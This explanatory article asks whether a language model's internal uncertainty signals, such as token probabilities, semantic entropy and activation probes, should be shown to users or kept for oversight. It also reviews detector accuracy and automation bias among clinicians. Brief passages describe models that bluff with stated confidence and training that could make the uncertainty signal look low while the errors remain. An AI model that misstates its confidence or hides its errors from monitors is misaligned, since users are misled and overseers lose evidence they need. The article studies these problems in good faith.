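# Should an AI model's internal uncertainty be shown to users or kept for oversight?

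## What is a model's internal uncertainty signal, and who could see it?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every piece that could come next. Those probabilities, and the much larger set of numbers the model computes to reach them, carry some information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong. An internal uncertainty signal is an estimate of error based on this information. It differs from stated confidence, which is what the model writes about its own reliability, such as "I'm not sure" or "90% confident". A developer can show the internal signal to users, keep it for its own monitoring, or try to do both.

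*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. One question was whether it is safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, said yes and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10, explaining that the total stayed within 4,000 mg a day. It overlooked the limit on a single dose, which is 1,000 mg under the rules the researchers applied. When the question was about taking 1,500 mg at once, the model correctly said no, with the same stated confidence and nothing in its tone to distinguish this answer from the wrong one.

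Suppose the developer had a small classifier reading the model's internal numbers during the first reply, and it estimated a 69% chance of an error. The reply is real, but this estimate is invented for illustration. The estimate could be visible to the person holding the tablets, to the pharmacy whose website carries the chatbot, only to an engineer at the developer, or to nobody. Who should see it depends partly on how useful such a number is, which depends on where it comes from.

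### Where the signal comes from

Language models process text as tokens, which are often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model assigned.

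The signal that takes the least compute is the token probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. (Programs usually store the logarithms, or logprobs, and add them up.) This product shrinks as answers get longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, although the model was no less certain at any step. A common fix is to average the logprobs, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, so both answers score 0.9. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this mean as a confidence score. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token reply have a probability of 0.99 and the figure for the dose has a probability of 0.3, the mean is still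 0.93, even though the dose was close to a guess.

Entropy describes how widely a set of probabilities spreads. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. A single certain outcome gives 0. Ten equally likely outcomes give ln 10, about 2.30. High entropy over the next token means that the model gave real weight to many continuations.

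Many of those continuations may mean the same thing, however. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and a model that splits its probability between them looks less certain than it is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured semantic entropy, which is entropy over meanings. They sampled ten answers to the same question at temperature 1 and used a second language model to judge whether the answers in each pair implied each other, given the question. Answers that did went into one cluster. They then added up the probability in each cluster and computed the entropy across clusters. A version that only counts the answers in each cluster, and so needs no probabilities, worked about as well.

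The counting version is easy to do by hand. Of ten sampled answers, let seven mean A, two mean B and one mean C. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, divides this figure by the largest possible value, here 2.30, to get a score between 0 and 1. The example scores 0.35. Both numbers describe the question rather than any one answer, so a user who received C, which the model produced once in ten tries, would see the same 0.80 as a user who received A. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a question from scores for a question together with its answer.

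Disagreement among samples detects arbitrary errors. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes names G12D. Clustering can go wrong, though. When some answers to a question about a broadcaster's launch were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998", the method put them in different clusters and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

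A more serious limit is that ten answers that agree give an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one in which the model's default answer and fifteen random samples all mean the same thing and are all wrong. Dosing questions seem prone to such errors, because a model that skips a rule once may well skip it every time. Kousar and colleagues asked every question five times. GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 OpenAI model that they ran without its reasoning mode, matched its own most common answer in 93.6% of runs on average, but that answer was right on only 54.8% of questions. For all eight models, consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address mistakes that a model has learned from faulty data or that come from systematic failures of reasoning.

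High readings can also be ambiguous, because the uncertainty may come from the question or from the model's lack of knowledge. One question in the dosing set asks about a second 500 mg of paracetamol when the first did not help, but leaves out how long ago the first was taken, so any sensible respondent would be unsure. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the question or the data aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token entropy and answer probability cannot separate the two by themselves. The difference matters for disclosure because the user can resolve the aleatoric uncertainty in this example by adding the time of the first dose.

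A probe draws on the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. At a given layer of the model, the activations for one token form a list *h*, with 4,096 entries in a model such as Llama 2 7B. A linear probe holds one weight for each entry. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

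p = σ(*w*·*h*)

Most versions also add a constant before the last step. With just three activations, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and weights *w* = (0.8, 0.3, −1), the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, the reading in the paracetamol case above.

The weights come from examples with known outcomes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long factual answers. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported, and fitted the probe so that *p* was high on the unsupported ones. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, so the training data contained a fair number of errors. Running the fitted probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes *h* anyway. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals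 into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) note that the activations exist before the next token appears, so a probe could, in principle, flag a mistake before the user reads it.

Semantic entropy needs ten answers, while a probe needs only one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the extra sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. But this probe may miss errors the model makes consistently, because its training labels record disagreement between answers, not whether the answers are true. A probe trained on labels of truth could in principle catch those errors, but it may fail on kinds of question that weren't in its training data, as Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*.

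When a model states its confidence as "9 out of 10", it generates the "9" like any other token in the reply, and nothing in that procedure ties the number to the probabilities behind the answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely stated confidence tracks those probabilities. They asked 30 publicly available models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared the rating with the probability that the model had assigned to its chosen answer. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. Models with further training to follow instructions tended to cluster their ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to mark one answer as less certain than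 another. The researchers do not treat the internal probability as the truth either. A weak correlation shows that the two measures differ, but finding out which is better requires comparing them with correct answers.

One technique, P(True), combines self-assessment with token probabilities. It asks the model whether its own answer is true or false, then reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

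### Calibrated and still useless

"Better" can mean several things, including better calibration and better discrimination. A signal is calibrated if its numbers match how often the answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

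The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest estimate gets the best expected score. Someone who believes an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 0.7, and 0.25 by reporting 0.9.

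Imagine a model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with three candidate signals running alongside it.

| Signal | Confidence it assigns | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 on every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 0.9 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.4 on 40 answers (16 right) | Yes | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Inflated | 0.99 on the 70 right answers, 0.95 on the 30 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0.27 |

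The constant signal is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to identify the 30 wrong answers. The inflated signal can be used to identify every error, yet its average confidence is 0.98 for a model that is right 70% of the time, and it has the worst Brier score of the three. Expected calibration error, which Kousar and colleagues also use, is a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average those differences, giving larger bands more weight. The result is 0.28 for the inflated signal and zero for the other two.

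Which property matters depends on the audience. A monitor that flags the most doubtful answers for review mainly needs the signal to rank answers correctly, so the inflated signal would work very well. The same signal would badly mislead a patient who reads "95%" next to a wrong dose. In principle, a developer can fix this by rescaling the numbers before showing them, if it has enough answers with known outcomes to work out the right scale, but rescaling cannot make the constant signal separate doubtful answers from reliable ones.

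### How training enters

Developers train a model in stages, and the later stages can alter all of these signals. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tends to leave its probabilities calibrated, because a model with a systematic bias could usually lower its prediction error by rescaling them. Post-training often begins with people comparing pairs of answers. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces many answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not the developer meant to encourage it. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and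 nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising for such tests produces models that bluff. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. An uncertainty signal is under training pressure if its own value influences which behaviour gets reinforced, and some developers do include confidence in the reward.

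### Who could see it, and in what form

Kang and colleagues sort the methods by how much access to the model they require. Anyone who can query a model can ask the same question ten times and compare the replies, or ask the model to state its confidence. Reading token probabilities requires an interface that returns them. OpenAI did not offer one for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, but it did later. Reading activations requires the model itself. Anyone can run a probe on an open-weight model, because its parameters are free to download, but only the developer can run one on a closed model unless it gives someone else access.

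The possible audiences differ in what they could do with a warning:

- The end user, such as the person with the paracetamol, reads the reply and decides. Some will check the leaflet, and some have no ready way to check.
- A professional user, such as a pharmacist or a lawyer, has the training to judge the answer and often a duty to do so, but may have little time.
- The deployer is an organisation that builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. A pharmacy chain could send doubtful dosing questions to its staff.
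- The developer's monitor is a system or person on the developer's side that watches the model's behaviour and flags cases for action. It sees many conversations at once, and could notice that doubtful dosing answers doubled after an update.
- An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a testing body, wants to check what the developer claims about the model, and usually depends on the developer for access.

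Disclosure can take several forms too. The simplest is a number beside the answer. Highlighting can mark just the dose in a sentence. Obeso and colleagues shade words in yellow, deeper as the probe's score rises, and leave words scoring under 0.4 unshaded. A system can also convert the signal into hedged wording, such as "I'm not certain, please check the packet", so that its stated confidence follows the internal signal by design. Or it can refuse to answer when the signal passes a threshold. A refusal reveals something about the signal without displaying it, although the user may be unable to tell whether the reason was doubt or company policy.

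The last option is to show users nothing, though the system can still use the signal. It might look up a source before it replies, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest for questions with high semantic entropy, or log the case for later review. A developer can also combine the forms, giving the pharmacist a highlighted draft, the public a refusal and an auditor the raw scores.

The first argument for showing users a model's uncertainty is that they bear the harm when an answer is wrong. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug might have checked the answer again if they had seen the uncertainty score available to the developer. Without that score, users fall back on the answer's tone, which is poor evidence of its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that frontier models produce false or unsupported content in 23.4% of medical reasoning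 tasks and express high confidence even then. Users also know things that a monitor does not, such as how serious a mistake would be and whether they can ask a pharmacist, so they are well placed to decide how much doubt is too much. Disclosure would also let outsiders check the signal. On this view, giving a confident answer despite internal signs of doubt amounts to withholding a known risk from the person exposed to it.

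One reason to keep the signal for oversight is that it can mislead users. It can show low uncertainty when a model makes the same error consistently, and users who see it may then check the answer less than if they saw no signal. Too many warnings on good answers may also teach users to ignore warnings. Showing the signal also gives the developer a commercial reason to make the model look confident, and training for that could lower the uncertainty readings without fixing the errors. Users and overseers would then both lose evidence of those errors. A developer that keeps the signal private can still use it to withhold an answer, pass the question to a person or repair the next version of the model, without giving anyone a reason to distort it.

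## How well does the signal track whether the model is right?

The arguments for showing the signal to users and for keeping it for oversight both depend on how often it is right. On familiar kinds of question, the best detectors do fairly well. In long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe separated invented names, dates and citations from supported ones with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. They reached 0.90 by training a small set of extra weights inside the model together with the probe. Because extra weights can change what the model writes, they also tried penalising departures from the original model's probabilities. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the penalised version left those probabilities almost unchanged and still scored 0.89.

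Later work has extended the method. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues tested open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that probes reading a single answer perform about as well as methods that sample many. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used one probe to find checkable claims and another to estimate whether each claim is false. They found this split critical for catching a high share of false claims. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) covers two models with a newer design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. It reports average AUCs of 0.75 and 0.76 for scoring individual tokens, which are 0.20 and 0.12 above the best simpler signal.

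A probe can also use activations from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave a second model the source passages, the question and the finished answer, then trained a probe on that model's activations to estimate whether the passages support the answer. A deployer or an auditor could use this method on answers from a closed model without the developer's help. However, because the estimate comes from the second model's activations, it may miss uncertainty that was present only in the model that wrote the answer.

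| Detector | Model whose activations or samples it uses | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, tested by Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Invented details in long factual answers | 0.71 |
| Linear probe, Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Invented details in long factual answers | 0.87 |
| Probe with extra weights, Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Invented details in long factual answers | 0.90 |
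| Probe with extra weights, Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Invented details in long medical answers | 0.91 |
| Probe with extra weights, Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Short trivia answers | 0.98 |
| Probe on a second model, Rathmayr and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Answers that go beyond the supplied passages | 0.89 |
| Token classifier, *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* | Gemma-4-26B | Wrong tokens in answers to factual questions | 0.75 |

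The stronger Llama-3.3-70B probe is less useful in practice than its AUC of 0.90 suggests. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, it catches 72% of invented ones, which Obeso and colleagues do not consider reliable enough for a product. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain because the labels contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

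The probe also targets invented details, but many errors combine real details incorrectly. The paracetamol reply, for example, contains nothing invented but doesn't account for the single-dose limit. The probe may still detect some of these errors, since it scored 0.88 on mathematics problems even though its training data included none.

### How much comes from the benchmark

Some published scores reflect the design of the test more than the detector's ability. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of right and wrong answers. In four of the six, the prompt itself contains a correct answer and a false one. A baseline that only compares the wording of the two answers, without using a language model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used collection. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its answers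 itself.

The evidence of a real signal was better on HaluBench, where the answers do not appear in the prompt. The paper's probe and a simpler design from 2023 both scored 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. Most methods that need no labelled examples scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The wording baseline scored 0.77, so differences in phrasing may explain part of the probes' success.

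The most pessimistic result in *PARALLAX* comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied passages and that people then checked. Both probes scored about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the benchmark as unsolved for methods that read activations. But Rathmayr and colleagues scored between 0.88 and 0.89 on it with four different second models. They trained on 15,090 labelled answers, whereas *PARALLAX* used a sample of 500, with 400 for training. The low scores in *PARALLAX* therefore seem more likely to come from too few examples than from a missing signal. If so, a good probe can require thousands of human judgements for one kind of task.

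A probe's judgements of whether the model is right may not carry over to another task. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on material increasingly unlike their training data. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on the model's middle layer scored 0.63 when it was trained and tested on the same collection of questions. It scored 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other collections, and 0.32 when trained on one collection from a different task. The probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the token probability was no better than chance. The fall was smaller when a language model judged which answers were correct.

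The activations still contained the information. Linear probes worked when trained and tested on the same collection, so the pattern that marks an error seems to differ between kinds of material. Probes therefore suit narrow products better. A pharmacy chain could collect labelled dosing questions and train a probe on them, but the maker of a general chatbot can't label everything people might ask.

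Better training helps somewhat. If wrong answers in a dataset tend to be longer than right ones, for example, a probe can learn to detect length instead of error. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each answer appears equally often with the correct word and the incorrect one, so its length doesn't help the probe tell them apart. They trained the probes on one trivia collection and tested them on two others, using three small models. The new probes beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons, but their AUCs were only 0.57 to 0.74.

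### Errors that the signal misses

An average over all errors can hide poor performance on some of them. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined how that working goes wrong on hard mathematics problems. They restarted two Qwen3 models several times from many points in each failed attempt. They counted an attempt as lost once the chance of a correct answer fell to 10% or less and stayed there. Some attempts were lost from the start because the problem was beyond the model. Others were lost at a particular step, such as one with a sign error. In near misses, the model could still have recovered at every point they tested.

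A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct was well calibrated overall, with an AUC of 0.81. However, on the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, it gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the attempts ruined by one step and 47% of near misses. For problems the model could not solve, the figure was within two percentage points of 81%, so a display based on this probe would reassure users about roughly four in five wrong answers to those problems. This is hard to see in the overall calibration because wrong answers were a minority of the data.

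The problem may lie in how the first probe was trained rather than in the activations. A second probe that read the same activations but was trained differently rated near misses as more likely to be correct than attempts ruined by one step. Reading activations also gave only a small advantage here. A classifier that used only features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 on the same model.

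An earlier mistake can also make the signal less reliable. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over several steps. They placed identical steps after either a correct history or one containing a mistake, and found that probes on the activations were much less accurate after a mistake. They suspected that these probes measure whether a step fits with what came before, so they built a test in which some steps were wrong but consistent with an earlier mistake, while others were right but contradicted it. The probes scored at or below chance, which means that they tended to rate the wrong steps as sounder.

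If the person with the paracetamol accepts the first reply and asks how many tablets to pack for a weekend, a count based on two 2,000 mg doses a day follows correctly from the earlier advice, and a probe of this kind could mark it as reliable. If the model instead corrected itself, the warning might appear beside the correction. The experiment used one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and conversation histories with deliberately inserted mistakes, so how often this happens in ordinary conversations is unknown. Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the current one. A probe on attention patterns scored well above chance on the same test, and combining it with a probe on activations raised the AUC on one set of tool-use tasks from 0.77 to 0.81.

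### What the model says about its own confidence

A developer could ask the model how sure it is instead of using the internal signal. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. But their comparison used raw probabilities, and a probe trained on answers with known outcomes is a stronger baseline.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such a probe with stated confidence on two open-weight reasoning models in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the activations just before the final answer. On SimpleQA, a dataset of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.66, compared with 0.075 for the probe. Across four datasets and both models, the probe's calibration error was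 5 to 38 times lower. The probe was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in every comparison.

This probe mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When the same question produced both right and wrong answers, the probe's AUC for telling them apart was only about 0.65. It can support a warning that the model is unreliable on similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular answer is wrong. On mathematics, the probe's ranking was still useful, but its percentages did not match how often the model was right.

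In other cases, stated confidence ranks answers as well as a probe does, but the percentages are off. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a model that predicts future events. The probe and the stated probability both had an AUC of 0.76. But predictions the model stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time, and the probe's calibration error was about half that of the stated probability. The probe would therefore help someone reading the percentages a good deal, but add almost nothing for a monitor that only ranks predictions.

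Rathmayr and colleagues found a wider gap when they asked their second models directly whether an answer went beyond its sources. The probability the models gave to "Yes" had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.73, while probes on the same four models scored at least 0.88. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, so the comparison shows what training can extract from the activations. A better prompt might narrow the gap.

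Outsiders can usually test only the confidence that the strongest commercial models state. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. Across models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80%, and 9% came with a stated confidence below 50%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. These results don't show how well a probe would work inside these models. The public evidence on probes comes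 from open-weight models, many of them small.

Models also express confidence through wording. A 2024 study led by Gal Yona compared that wording with the models' internal uncertainty, measured by how likely a model was to contradict itself if asked again. Models typically sounded decisive even when their repeated answers conflicted. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that fixing this mismatch is more tractable than detecting every error, because a model only needs to match its wording to its own uncertainty, and everything required for that is inside the model. They accept that errors made with real internal confidence would remain. For example, a model that gives the same wrong dose every time could sound certain and still meet this standard.

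*SelfReflect*, a 2025 study from Apple, tested models on a harder task, summarising the range of answers they might give and how likely each one is (for instance, "probably 1998, but possibly 1996"). Models could not do this reliably on their own, even with reasoning or extra training. They did much better when the researchers sampled several answers and put them in the prompt for the model to summarise. A product using this method would again need the extra computation of repeated sampling.

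Training can improve the calibration of the numerical confidence a model states. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in thousands of Qwen3-14B's answers with the probe's estimate, then trained the base version of the model on the edited text. On question sets outside the training data, the calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.11. Users of such a model could see a fairly well-calibrated number without access to its activations.

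### What accuracy each use demands

Whether these results are good enough depends on what happens after a warning. If the model refuses to answer, every false alarm withholds a correct answer. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUC of 0.71 for a model that is wrong on 25% of questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was about 28% with an AUC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only with an AUC of 0.95 or higher. Obeso and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When they stopped Llama-3.3-70B from answering wherever the probe's score was high, they lost about half of the correct answers to get a meaningful reduction in errors.

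A warning beside the text leaves the answer available, but it has to be right often enough for people to take it seriously. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false, and that a detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Among 1,000 claims, 50 are false and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 true claims. The share of flags that are right is

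40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

so about seven in ten warnings point at something true. This detector is slightly better than the 72% that Obeso and colleagues measured at the same rate of false alarms. A long answer with 40 claims would contain two false ones on average and carry between five and six highlights, nearly four of them mistaken.

The absence of a flag is more informative. Of the 865 unflagged claims, 10 are false, or 1.2%, compared with 5% of all claims. This helps a reader who has time to check only the flagged claims. But a reader who treats the unflagged claims as verified would accept one in five of the false claims.

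As models improve, the same detector's warnings become less reliable. If only 1% of claims are false, it flags 8 false claims and 99 true ones per 1,000, so fewer than one warning in thirteen is right. Rathmayr and colleagues observed a similar decline in real data. Their best probe's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.76 across all six models, where 35% of answers contained unsupported material. It fell to 0.40 on the two models where about 10% of answers did.

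A monitor that sends the most suspicious 1% of claims to reviewers can be useful even if it misses most errors. Suppose it checks 100,000 claims a day, 5,000 of them false, with a strict threshold that catches 15% of the false claims and wrongly flags 0.25% of the true ones. Reviewers then receive about 990 claims, of which 750, or roughly three in four, are false. Missing the other 85% of errors would be unacceptable if the monitor were meant to protect individual users, but 750 confirmed errors a day can show the developer which topics the model needs to handle better.

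AUC is a poor guide for this use because it averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor of this kind depends only on the strictest ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that a more complex probe raised the AUC on long factual answers from 0.90 to 0.95, but raised the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate only from 69% to 70%. The paper's AUC figures are also identical to its accuracy figures, which suggests a reporting mistake, so the share caught is safer to rely on. Even a 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for a monitor that reviews 1% of claims. A developer planning such a monitor would have to measure its detector at the threshold it intends to use.

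Percentages shown to users have to be accurate for each kind of question those users ask, including kinds that were rare in the training data. A monitor that only ranks answers doesn't need accurate percentages, but systematic blind spots in the probe harm both uses. If the probe scores the paracetamol mistake as safe, the user gets no warning and the reply never reaches the reviewers' queue, however often the model repeats it. To find such errors, the developer also has to check a random sample of the answers that the probe scored as safe.

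## How readily do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

A wrong answer harms a user only if the user acts on it, so the value of a warning depends on how often users would act on wrong answers without one. Research on this began in aviation, where autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent about checking them. The tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even against other evidence, became known as automation bias. Researchers later found it among clinicians who used software to read heart traces or check prescriptions. In a 2012 review of that work, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the review's range for such switches as 6% to 11%.

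Acting on wrong advice is called a commission error. The person with the paracetamol would make one by taking the 2,000 mg that the chatbot approved. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reader might check only the highlighted claims in a long answer and overlook a false claim that the probe missed.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that people miss problems a machine fails to flag, and follow its wrong advice, largely because of how they divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to a task that a machine usually handles well. If the machine raises no alarm, they look less closely for trouble. If it gives advice, they gather less evidence of their own, or think less about the evidence they have, and miss signs that the advice is wrong.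 The review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Omission errors can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without marks from an AI system. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked without it. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the figures do not show how often this happens in a clinic, but they suggest that people can take a missing mark as a sign that nothing is there.

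### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment on commission errors, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

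These readings had no real consequences, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it doesn't show how many patients this affects. The effect is not limited to AI advice. In a 2021 experiment that Sánchez also covers, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

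*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with optional access to recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Unlike the radiologists, who saw a suggestion with every image, these physicians chose whether to look. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

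Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop in the cases with flawed advice was probably larger. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the training helped, but it does show that trained physicians were still misled.

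*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) tested advice that contained a model's own mistakes. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

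Nearly all of these reversals came with a citation that the physician found convincing. Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain both the convincing citations and the changes of mind.

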